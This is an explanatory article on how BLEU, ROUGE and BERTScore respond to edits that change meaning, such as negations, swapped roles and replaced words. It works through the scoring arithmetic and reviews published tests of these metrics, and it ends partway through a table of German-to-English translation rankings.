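# How text-similarity metrics respond to edits that change meaning

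## What similarity metrics are for, and what they should notice

A text-similarity metric takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. One text, the reference, counts as correct, such as a professional translation or an expert's answer to a question. The other, the candidate, is the text being assessed, and is usually machine-written. Most metrics return a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for more similar texts. Developers use these metrics because human assessment is slow and expensive, while a program can score thousands of candidates in one run.

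People who use these scores generally want to know whether two texts say the same thing, which is a narrower question than whether they are alike. Similar texts often mean the same thing, but a meaning-altering edit, one that changes what a text says, can involve only a single word. How a metric's score responds to such edits therefore directly tests whether it measures meaning or only something that usually accompanies meaning.

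### Where people use the scores

The two oldest metrics still in wide use are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. BLEU (2002) counts how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE (2004) mostly measures how much of the reference the candidate recovers. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the field, by 2010 BLEU had effectively become the standard for translation papers and ROUGE the standard for summarisation papers.

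BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on translation. In summarisation, the most common metrics were ROUGE and BERTScore, a metric from 2020 that uses a neural language model to compare words. Of the 113 medical studies reviewed in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore. The share of papers that prompt large language models to act as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but about 95% of papers still report an automatic metric. When Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand, they found that the papers stated which quality a metric was supposed to measure in only 21–36% of mentions.

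Outside research papers, developers use the same metrics to check generated answers. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for tools the company is now retiring, describes a grader that compares a model's answer with a reference answer, using BLEU, ROUGE or one of several other measures, and applies a pass mark set by the developer. Microsoft's *textual similarity evaluators* work in a similar way, but Microsoft calls the reference "ground truth". Fact-checking researchers similarly need to compare the claims a model extracts from a document with those a person extracted.

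Retrieval is slightly different because neither text counts as correct. A search system compares a query with many documents and returns the closest ones. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that telling a document on quantum entanglement from one on quantum computing may be enough for this purpose. A search for evidence on a drug interaction should arguably return both the studies that found it and the studies that found the opposite. But a system that goes on to combine the documents it retrieved has to distinguish a paper stating that a drug treats a disease from one stating that the drug causes side effects resembling that disease, and an error could harm a patient.

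### N-grams, embeddings and cosine similarity

Metrics compare texts either through the words themselves or through numbers that represent them. The first approach uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "the weather is cold today" contains five 1-grams and four 2-grams ("the weather", "weather is", "is cold", "cold today"). *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) compares this sentence with "it is freezing today". The two share the words "is" and "today" but no 2-grams. A metric that counts shared n-grams will therefore give the pair a low score, although most readers would accept one as a fair restatement of the other.

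The second approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a word in its context or a whole text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with related content tend to receive similar lists. An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it helps to picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows agree in direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two arrows:

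cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Tavakolian and colleagues work through an example with three invented numbers per sentence. "The weather is cold today" has the embedding (0.80, 0.50, 0.30), and "it is freezing today" has (0.75, 0.55, 0.35). Multiplying the matching numbers gives 0.600, 0.275 and 0.105, which add up to 0.98. The embeddings have lengths of about 0.990 and 0.994, so their cosine is 0.98 / (0.990 × 0.994), or roughly 0.996. An unrelated sentence about a dog asleep on a sofa, with the embedding (0.10, 0.20, 0.90), has a cosine of about 0.49 with the first. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Whether a real model places two sentences close together depends on its training, and the formula does not guarantee that sentences placed close together agree.

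### Two demands on a metric

Three short sentences will serve as the running example:

- Original: "drug A increases the effect of drug B"
- Altered: "drug A decreases the effect of drug B"
- Faithful: "drug B works more strongly when taken with drug A"

The original and the faithful sentence form a faithful pair, two texts with the same content in different words. The original and the altered sentence form an altered pair, in which someone has deliberately changed the content. A good metric should give the faithful pair a high score and the altered pair a lower one. This example is hard for any method that relies on wording, because the altered sentence differs from the original in one word out of eight, while the faithful sentence keeps little besides the names of the drugs.

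A metric can easily meet either demand alone. One that returned 1 for every pair would never mark down a faithful rewording, and one that returned 1 for identical texts and 0 for everything else would catch every edit. Tests therefore need both faithful rewordings and edits that change meaning. *MUTT* (Boag, Campos and colleagues, 2016) ran such tests on sentences describing pictures and videos. When an edit changed the meaning, such as from "A jet is flying" to "A jet is not flying", a metric passed if it scored the original higher. When an edit kept the meaning, such as from active to passive, the metric passed if the new score stayed within 15% of the old one.

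On the first test, BLEU scored the original above the negated sentence in 97.5–99.7% of cases, depending on the type of negation and the number of references. On the second, only 3.8–7.6% of the active-to-passive rewordings stayed within the 15% band. Boag and colleagues also built a simple metric for comparison, which averages the embeddings of each sentence's words and takes the cosine between the averages. Its results were nearly the opposite. It passed 80–85% of the active-to-passive rewordings, but it passed 0% when the researchers scrambled the order of the phrases, producing strings such as "Is slicing garlics a woman". It failed there because an average doesn't depend on word order. That also explains its success with the passive sentences, so that success is weak evidence that the metric measures meaning.

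A single comparison can test both demands. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) compares a faithful candidate and an altered one with the same reference, and the metric should give the faithful one the higher score. If the reference says that trade "has increased to more than $100 billion a year", a metric should prefer the version with "one hundred billion dollars" to the version with "$814 billion". Chen and Eger deliberately chose altered texts with wording close to the reference and faithful texts with wording further from it. On these hard pairs, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. They would do better on easier pairs.

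Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, ask for a longer ranking, in which a document with surface noise, such as typing errors, scores above its summary, and the summary scores above a version with changed meaning. The best of nine metrics reached 0.333 out of 1. The only meaning changes listed in the paper's appendix are shuffled sentences and shuffled words, so this result is mainly evidence about how metrics handle word order and noise, and it shows very little about how they handle replaced facts.

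It is also unclear how far a score should fall. Boag and colleagues based their tests on a dataset in which people had rated how related the two sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5. Pairs such as "A man is playing a harp" and "There is no man playing a harp" averaged about 3.6 and ranged from 2.5 to 4.5. These ratings are reasonable, since the sentences contradict each other but share a topic. A metric that gives such a pair a high score may be a sound measure of relatedness, but it will mislead a user who takes the score to mean that the texts agree.

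### Kinds of edit

Wei and colleagues start from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as things (nodes) and the links between them (edges). They classify edits by whether they delete or replace something, and by whether they act on an entity (a thing the text is about) or a relation (the stated link between two things). The table below lists the four combinations first, then three other edits that recur in the research.

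| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entity deletion | drug A increases the effect of drug B and drug C | drug A increases the effect of drug B |
| Entity replacement | drug A increases the effect of drug B | drug A increases the effect of drug C |
| Relation deletion | drug A increases the effect of drug B and slows its breakdown | drug A increases the effect of drug B |
| Relation replacement | drug A increases the effect of drug B | drug A decreases the effect of drug B |
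| Negation | drug A increases the effect of drug B | drug A does not increase the effect of drug B |
| Role swap | drug A increases the effect of drug B | drug B increases the effect of drug A |
| Changed number | drug A increases the effect of drug B by 20% | drug A increases the effect of drug B by 200% |

After a deletion of the kind in the table, the remaining text is still true if the original was, but the reader learns less. A replacement introduces a claim that the original does not support. Deleting a qualification can do the same, since cutting "for adults" from "drug A is safe for adults" leaves a broader claim than the original made. Studies also differ in what they delete. Wei and colleagues remove an entity and every link attached to it, whereas Chen and Eger drop between roughly 1% and 20% of a sentence's words at random.

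Replacements usually stay within a type so that the new text remains plausible. In the *Semantic-KG* tests, only another person can replace a person, and a hand-made list specifies which relations can replace which. For example, "increases effect" can become "decreases effect", and the "child" relation between Henry VIII and Elizabeth I can become "parent" or "spouse".

Negation resembles relation replacement but produces a weaker claim, since a drug that does not increase an effect may leave it unchanged. It is also easy to automate. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) finds the main verb and inserts "not" after an auxiliary ("has not worked") or adds a form of "do" with "not" ("did not publish"). It skips sentences that already contain a negation.

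A role swap exchanges the places of two entities in a relation without adding or removing any words. In a graph, this reverses the arrow between them. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, give an example in which the reference is "The cat sat on a mat". Word-based metrics typically give "The mat sat on a cat" a higher score than "My cat sat on a rug".

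Changing a number alters neither an entity nor a relation in the ordinary sense, and other edits fit a scheme of entities and relations no better. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) edited sentences from two Quebec statutes by multiplying amounts by ten, changing "all" to "certain", swapping "before" and "after", or replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which turns a duty into a discretion. Wei and colleagues accept that deleting and replacing parts of a graph also can't represent changes of tone, intent or implication.

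### Two senses of failing to notice

When researchers report that a metric fails to detect an edit, they may mean either of two things. The first is that the score does not fall at all. For example, "drug A increases the effect of drug B" and "drug B increases the effect of drug A" contain the same words, so a metric that averages word embeddings gives both the same average, and the score stays the same. No pass mark could separate the two sentences, because averaging discards word order, which is their only difference.

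The second is that the score falls, but by too little to change a decision. The same averaging metric scored the original sentence above the version with a negated verb in 61–75% of cases, but the two scores were always within 15% of each other.

Baral measured this second kind of failure on 373 edited statutory sentences, which kept an average of 93% word overlap with the originals. Seven metrics, all BERTScore variants or cosines of sentence embeddings, always scored a sentence higher against itself than against its edited version, so they passed a ranking test perfectly. But the edits lowered the score by only a small share of the distance between an identical pair and an unrelated pair. This share, called the margin fraction, was between 0.022 and 0.039. One BERTScore variant gave identical sentences 1.000, unrelated ones 0.193, and sentences with reversed legal force an average of 0.982.

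A drop that small could still be useful if faithful rewordings lowered the score even less. A developer could then set the pass mark at 0.99 and reject the altered statutes. Baral acknowledges that the test did not include faithful rewordings, so the margin fraction alone cannot show whether such a pass mark would work. There is reason to doubt it would for metrics based on wording, because the harmless change between active and passive voice often moved the BLEU score by more than 15%. In the running example, too, the drop when "increases" becomes "decreases" matters less than how it compares with the drop for the faithful rewording.

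## How BLEU and ROUGE respond to deleted and replaced words

BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences by fixed rules, so anyone can calculate by hand how much an edit will lower the score. The drop depends on how many matches the edit breaks, not on what the words mean.

### How BLEU computes its score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The calculation starts from precision, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A program works this out separately for 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams:

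pₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the candidate

BLEU clips matches so that an n-gram cannot count more often than it occurs in the reference. The candidate "drug drug drug drug" would otherwise have a perfect 1-gram precision against the reference "drug A increases the effect of drug B". Because "drug" occurs only twice in the reference, only two of the candidate's four words count, and the precision is 0.5.

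BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. If any of them is zero, the score is zero.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, because a single correct phrase contains no wrong n-grams. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the number of words in the candidate and r the number in the reference, then

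BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where a program adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing. Many people also apply it to single sentences, which often have no matching 4-gram. Some versions "smooth" the score by replacing a zero with a small number.

### How ROUGE computes its score

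Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared 2-grams. The original version divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, which gives recall:

recall = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

Many current studies also calculate precision, as in BLEU, and report the F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

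F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the candidate, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference.

Published ROUGE scores don't always follow the same convention. For "the weather is cold today" and "it is freezing today", Tavakolian and colleagues give a ROUGE-1 of 0.4, which is a recall, and a ROUGE-L of 0.44, which is an F1. If both were computed the same way, ROUGE-L could not be higher, because every word in the longest common subsequence is also a shared word. Some programs also reduce words to their stems before counting, so that "increase" matches "increases". *WILSON* (2026), a study of diagnostic text generated from pathology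 images, uses ROUGE with stemming.

### Scores for the running example

In the running example, the reference is "drug A increases the effect of drug B" and the altered text has "decreases" in place of "increases". Seven of the eight words match, so ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 7/8, or 0.875. BLEU also counts longer n-grams, and those that contain the replaced word do not match. The precisions for n-grams of one to four words are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, which multiply to 0.125. The two texts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is the fourth root of 0.125, or about 0.59.

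The faithful text, "drug B works more strongly when taken with drug A", shares only four words with the reference: "drug" twice, "A" and "B". Its recall is 4/8 and its precision is 4/10, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.44. It has two matching 2-grams ("drug A" and "drug B") but no matching 3-grams, so its unsmoothed BLEU is 0. A common smoothing rule, which counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter, raises the BLEU score to about 0.12.

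The table adds four other candidates. All ROUGE values are F1 without stemming, and BLEU is unsmoothed.

| Candidate | Same meaning? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug A boosts the effect of drug B | yes | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| drug B works more strongly when taken with drug A | yes | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |
| drug A decreases the effect of drug B | no | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
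| drug A increases the effect of drug C | no | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| drug B increases the effect of drug A | no | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| drug A does not increase the effect of drug B | no | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

All four altered texts score higher than the faithful rewording on every metric, so no threshold could accept the rewording and reject any of them. "Boosts" and "decreases" receive identical scores because neither word occurs in the reference and both are in the same position. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, gives a similar example. A review gets no credit for using "inadequate" where the reference uses "insufficient", while one that uses the reference's vocabulary to argue for the opposite conclusion scores well.

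The scores also vary among the altered texts for reasons unrelated to meaning. Replacing "B" with "C" leaves BLEU at 0.84, compared with 0.59 for "decreases", although both edits change one word and make the sentence false. "B" is the last word, so only one n-gram of each length contains it. A word in the middle of a longer sentence belongs to two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, and replacing it breaks all of them. BLEU therefore usually falls further than ROUGE-1 after a replacement. For the same reason, BLEU could appear more sensitive to relations than to entities in a test where the relations merely tend to be nearer the middle of the sentence.

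Stemming can make the scores less sensitive. With stemming, "increase" in the negated sentence counts as a match, which raises that sentence's ROUGE-1 from 0.78 to 0.89, above the score for the sentence with "boosts".

### Deleted words

Deletion lowers the two metrics in different ways. Suppose a candidate drops the last five words of a 20-word reference. Every remaining n-gram also occurs in the reference, so all four BLEU precisions are 1. Only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to e^(1 − 20/15), or about 0.72. ROUGE-1 recall falls to 15/20, or 0.75, but ROUGE-1 precision stays at 1, so the F1 is about 0.86.

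If the five missing words come from the middle, the cut also joins two words that were not adjacent in the reference. This creates one wrong 2-gram, two wrong 3-grams and three wrong 4-grams, and BLEU falls to about 0.63. ROUGE-1 is the same as before because it ignores word order.

The scores also depend on which text serves as the reference. If the 15-word text is the reference and the 20-word text is the candidate, the candidate contains five unsupported words. ROUGE-1 recall is still 1, because the candidate contains every word of the reference. Reporting only recall would therefore leave an invented claim undetected, however long it was, if the rest of the text was intact. BLEU applies no brevity penalty here, but the extra words lower its n-gram precisions, and the score is about 0.73.

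Deleting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Saadany and Orăsan found an Arabic tweet that Twitter's machine translation rendered without the word "not". The correct translation was "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God not forgive you", but the machine version asked God to forgive. With punctuation ignored, the formulas above give the machine version a BLEU of about 0.78 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.96. A correct translation with "hungry" in place of "starving" gets only 0.73 and 0.92, because replacing that word breaks more matches than deleting "not" does.

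### Dilution in longer texts

Replacing one word in a text of n words lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/n if the two texts were otherwise identical. The score falls by 0.125 in an eight-word sentence, 0.05 in a 20-word text and 0.01 in a 100-word text. For BLEU, a replacement in the middle of the text breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, an average of 2.5, so the score falls by about 2.5/n in a long text. BLEU is about 0.86 after one replacement in 20 words and 0.97 after one in 100. Changing "increases" to "decreases" in a 500-word medical summary would leave BLEU at about 0.995 and ROUGE-1 at 0.998.

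*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about tools that revise documents. If a tool has to replace one passage and writes something completely wrong, its scores on BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics still approach 1 as the unchanged part of the document grows. The paper cites a 2022 benchmark on updating facts in text, where a baseline that copied the old text unchanged scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE.

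They also measured the effect on computer code, where running tests shows whether a revision is right. Nine language models each produced three corrections for each of 984 faulty programs, and about 45% of the corrections passed the tests. BLEU's correlation with passing was about 0.51. The researchers then added the same long string of random characters to the start of the original program, the reference correction and the model's correction. This did not affect which corrections worked, but it reduced the share of text changed by the reference correction from 5% to 0.5%. The correlation fell to about 0.45. On a second dataset, whose edits covered a larger part of each program, the differences between metrics were too small to be significant.

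Gruzinov and colleagues point out that stretching a dataset's scores from a range of 0.95 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1 does not change the correlation, because the pairs keep their order and relative spacing. Their own metric removes the text common to all three versions and compares the rest. Its correlation with passing was 0.64 on the first dataset, and the added characters did not affect it. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) also rejects BLEU, because a corrected sentence consists mostly of copied words, and scores only the corrections.

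Removing shared text solves the problem of length, but the comparison is still literal. In the running example, it would leave "increases" to be compared with "decreases" in the altered text and with "boosts" in the harmless one, and neither pair matches. These methods also require the text from before the revision, which is usually unavailable when someone compares a generated answer with a reference answer.

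In very short texts, by contrast, BLEU can drop too much after a small edit. *SMCLM* (2025), a study of paraphrase generation, notes that BLEU can be zero for short sentences that differ in one word. In a seven-word sentence, all four 4-grams contain the middle word, so replacing it with a perfect synonym reduces unsmoothed BLEU from 1 to 0.

### Frequent words and important words

Every word counts equally, so the words that occur most often have the most influence on a test-set score. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured this on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with five human-written captions per picture. They treated one caption per picture as if it were a system's output and the other four as references, then replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with an "unknown word" marker. This removes the word's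 content but keeps the caption's length, so the brevity penalty does not affect the result.

| Word replaced by the marker | Share of all words | Fall in BLEU (from 19.95) | Fall in ROUGE-L (from 47.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "people" | 0.61% | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| "standing" | 0.88% | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| "man" | 1.21% | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 10.75 | 12.6 |
| random content words | 16.7% | 6.32 | 5.7 |

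A system that left out every "a" would lose more than half of its BLEU score, while one that never mentioned people would lose less than half a point, which a developer could easily overlook. Caglayan and colleagues conclude that the metrics penalise errors in very frequent words far more than errors that matter for the meaning.

The difference between "a" and "people" is mostly due to frequency, since "a" occurs 27 times as often. For each 1% of words replaced, BLEU falls by nearly the same amount, about 0.64 points for "a" and 0.69 for "people". Comparing "a" with random content words is more informative because the number of replacements is the same. Replacing the content words lowered BLEU only about 60% as much as replacing "a", but it lowered BERTScore more.

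A likely reason is that people describe the same picture with different nouns and verbs but nearly always use "a". Many of the content words already matched nothing in the other captions, so removing them did not lower the score. The effect is stronger for rare words. When the researchers replaced all words below a frequency cut-off, which made up 1.44% of the total, BLEU fell by only about 0.15 points.

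Caglayan and colleagues also changed every "woman" to "man", which lowered BLEU by about 0.3 points and ROUGE-L by 0.4. These are averages over the whole test set, and most captions don't contain the word, so the fall in the affected captions must be larger. Even so, the average fall is small compared with the effect of ordinary variation in wording. Human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU against other people's captions of the same pictures, whereas a captioning model's output averaged 30.3. A developer comparing two systems with BLEU would therefore see a much larger difference if one had a more conventional style than if one confused women with men.

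### Reversed sentiment in translations

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, compared harmful and harmless replacements. They edited each of 100 restaurant reviews by hand in several ways. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless edit changed "us" to "him", and the harmful edit changed "horrible" to "nice". A third version changed both words, and a fourth was nonsense ("But the team was so to him").

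The average scores for the harmless and the critical edit differed by at most three points on a 100-point scale for each of the three metrics in the paper's title. The nonsense versions scored far lower. In one review, changing "best" to "worst" gave a BLEU of 0.73, and changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.76. Word position may also explain this small gap, since "crusted" is the second-last word and belongs to fewer 4-grams than "best".

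Real translations can also differ from the reference in several harmless ways at once, which can lower their BLEU score as much as a change in meaning does. One translation had "anger" instead of "happiness" in a tweet whose reference was "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!". Another kept the sentiment but began "My love is like clouds" where the reference had "Sweetie like clouds". Both translations scored 0.65 on BLEU.

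These results would improve if a metric gave more weight to the words that matter. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from logs of people revising text that a language model had suggested. BLEU and ROUGE-L each had a correlation of about −0.50 with editing time, negative because more similar texts needed less work. The correlation was 0.59 for a plain count of changed characters and 0.69 for a version that gave more weight to factual corrections and rewritten meaning. Weighting helped, but it cannot explain the whole gap between the weighted count and BLEU, because the unweighted count also did better than BLEU.

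### Larger tests on translation

The caption and restaurant studies tried only a few kinds of edit. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested 35 kinds in *DEMETR*, with about 1,000 examples of most. They took machine translations into English from ten languages, corrected the serious mistakes, and introduced one error into each translation. Each metric compared both versions with a human translation and passed if it scored the version without the error strictly higher.

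BLEU passed 78.7% of the time and ROUGE-2 passed 66.6%. On errors that the researchers classed as critical, such as a wrong number, a negation or a different person's name, BLEU passed 80.3% of the time and ROUGE-2 passed 76.9%. Most of the learned metrics, which use neural language models, passed about 95% of the time or more.

In the running example, any replacement lowers the BLEU score because the candidate starts out identical to the reference. A real translation already differs from the reference, which is why BLEU can fail a fifth of these tests. If the reference has "physician" and the translation has "doctor", changing "doctor" to "lawyer" breaks no match and leaves the score unchanged. Karpinska and colleagues count such ties as failures. An extra word almost always adds n-grams that match nothing. This helps to explain why BLEU passed 93.2% of the time when the error was a repeated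 last word ("duty free free") but only 69.5% when a word became too general, such as "religious ceremonies" turning into "religious activities". ROUGE-2 passed 99.7% and 63.3% of the same tests.

*DEMETR* includes no faithful rewordings, so the high pass rates of learned metrics do not show that they would rank a faithfully reworded translation above an altered one. BERTScore did no better than chance on Chen and Eger's harder pairs, which suggests that some learned metrics would not.

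Later metrics handle particular errors better. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) further trained BLEURT, an existing learned metric, on negated sentences. Negations and antonyms in the *DEMETR* examples lowered the new version's score more than any other metric's. *xCOMET* (2023), a learned metric that also marks where the errors in a translation are, detected most of the errors its developers inserted, and detected negations and wrong numbers most easily. BLEU and ROUGE sometimes have a smaller role alongside such metrics. For example, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* reports both but does not use them to choose between models.

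## How BERTScore responds to deleted and replaced words

BLEU and ROUGE treat any two different words as a complete mismatch. BERTScore measures how similar the words are, so it can give a candidate credit for "boosts" where the reference has "increases", but it gives almost as much credit for "decreases". Like most of BERTScore's weaknesses, this one comes from a specific step in the calculation.

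### How BERTScore computes its score

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced the metric in *BERTScore*. A program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model, originally BERT, then produces an embedding for each token. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so the two occurrences of "drug" in the running example have slightly different embeddings. Each layer of the model produces its own embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. For English they recommend RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same type, and use the 17th of its 24 layers.

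The program then calculates the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. This gives a matrix with one row per reference token and one column per candidate token. Greedy matching pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a partner. The score comes from these best matches:

recall = average of the highest cosine in each row

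precision = average of the highest cosine in each column

The F1 combines the two in the same way as for ROUGE.

Users can also give rare words more weight. Each token is then weighted by its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. A word that occurs in one of 100 references has a weight of about 4.6, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.69. This should help when an edit changes an unusual name. It could hurt in a collection of drug-interaction sentences, where "increases" may occur in half the references and so would count for little. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped in some tests but not in others.

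### A replaced word

The matrix below is for a shortened version of the running example, with "A increases B" as the reference and "A decreases B" as the candidate. The cosines are made up for illustration.

| Reference token | A | decreases | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.98** | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| increases | 0.78 | **0.93** | 0.79 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.79 | **0.98** |

The highest value in each row and column is in bold. Recall and precision are both (0.98 + 0.93 + 0.98) / 3, or about 0.963, so F1 is too. "A" and "B" score slightly below 1 because changing the verb also changes their context.

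The cosine between "increases" and "decreases" is high because BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Both verbs fit the gap in "drug A ... the effect of drug B", so the model tends to give them similar embeddings. The same is true of two weekdays, two drugs or two quantities. Earlier tests of BERT, which Hanna and Bojar (2021) review in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, showed that it encoded limited information about antonyms and represented numbers imprecisely.

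Averaging then reduces the effect of the one weaker match. In the full eight-word sentence, seven matches of 0.98 and one of 0.93 give a score of 0.974. If "boosts" has a cosine of 0.95 with "increases", the harmless replacement scores 0.976. BERTScore would rank the two correctly, which BLEU and ROUGE cannot do, but the gap is less than 0.003. In a 100-word text it would be 0.0002. The freer rewording, "drug B works more strongly when taken with drug A", would outscore the altered sentence only if its best matches averaged more than 0.974. That is unlikely because words such as "when" and "taken" have no close counterpart in the reference.

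### Deleted words and swapped roles

Deleting words mainly lowers recall, and only to the extent that the missing tokens lack close matches in the candidate. Suppose the reference is "drug A increases the effect of drug B and drug C" and the candidate omits "and drug C". All eight remaining tokens have close matches, so precision stays at about 0.98. The three missing tokens also have matches in the candidate. The third "drug" matches another "drug" (0.95), "C" matches "B" (0.88), and "and" matches whichever token is nearest (0.80). With these illustrative values, recall is 0.952 and F1 is 0.966. ROUGE-1 gives the missing words no credit, so its F1 is 0.84.

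BERTScore uses greedy matching, which lets several tokens share one partner. Zhang and colleagues compared it with optimal matching, which limits sharing by finding the best overall assignment between the two texts. On translations from seven languages, optimal matching did not consistently agree better with human ratings than greedy matching.

It would not solve the problem of role swaps either. "Drug B increases the effect of drug A" contains the same words as the original, so every token has an identical partner under either rule, and neither rule accounts for which drug acts on which. If the embeddings ignored context, the score would be exactly 1. It can fall below 1 only because the model represents "A" somewhat differently in its new position.

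Zhang and colleagues tested how much context helps, using 667 sentence pairs from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). PAWS includes pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". For comparison, they used 5,000 ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, some duplicates and others merely related. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

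| Method | AUC on Quora pairs | AUC on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERT classifier trained on Quora pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT classifier trained on Quora pairs and PAWS | not reported | 0.831 |

Context clearly helps, since BLEU and ROUGE-L fall almost to chance and BERTScore does not. But BERTScore still scores a non-paraphrase above a paraphrase nearly a third of the time. The last row suggests that a BERT model can learn to classify many of these pairs correctly when its training includes similar examples, which BERTScore's does not. PAWS is also easier in one respect than the pairs on which Chen and Eger found BERTScore no better than chance. The true paraphrases in PAWS also share most of their words, so favouring shared wording does not lower a metric's accuracy.

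### Crowded scores and baseline rescaling

Raw BERTScore values rarely come near 0, although a cosine can be as low as −1. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's developers, gives the usual range for RoBERTa-large as 0.85 to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute these high values to the geometry of the embeddings. The embeddings of different tokens point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have high cosines. Greedy matching raises the values further because it keeps only the highest cosine for each token.

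A high raw score can therefore mean very little. In an example from *RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022), the reference is about an astronomer who discovered an asteroid, and the candidate is a garbled sentence about the Polish Academy of Science. The candidate's BLEU score is 0, but its BERTScore is 0.81. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of reconstructing language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs that ignored the recordings got comparatively high BERTScores, although nearly every word was wrong.

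Baseline rescaling spreads the values out. For each language and model, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences with other random sentences and averaged their scores. This average is the baseline, b, and the rescaled score is

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, identical texts still score 1 and random pairs score about 0. In the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, the developers' software package, one example has an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. The baseline is therefore about 0.83, and rescaling magnifies every difference about sixfold. A raw pass mark of 0.90 is equivalent to 0.41 after rescaling.

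*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports average F1 values of 0.833 to 0.848 for answers that share few words with the references, and describes them as showing high semantic alignment. If these are raw scores from RoBERTa-large, they correspond to rescaled scores of about 0.01 to 0.10, barely above the level of random sentence pairs.

Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which of two candidates scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. In the illustrative example, the score for "decreases", which changes the meaning, would fall from 0.974 to roughly 0.85, and the score for the harmless "boosts" would fall from 0.976 to roughly 0.86.

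### Factual errors in translations

Zhang and colleagues illustrate such misrankings with 560 German-to-English translations. They ranked the translations separately by human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU, with rank 1 for the translation most similar to its reference. The table shows some of the cases where the rankings disagreed most.

| Difference between reference and candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
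|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge of "German" becomes knowledge of "English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
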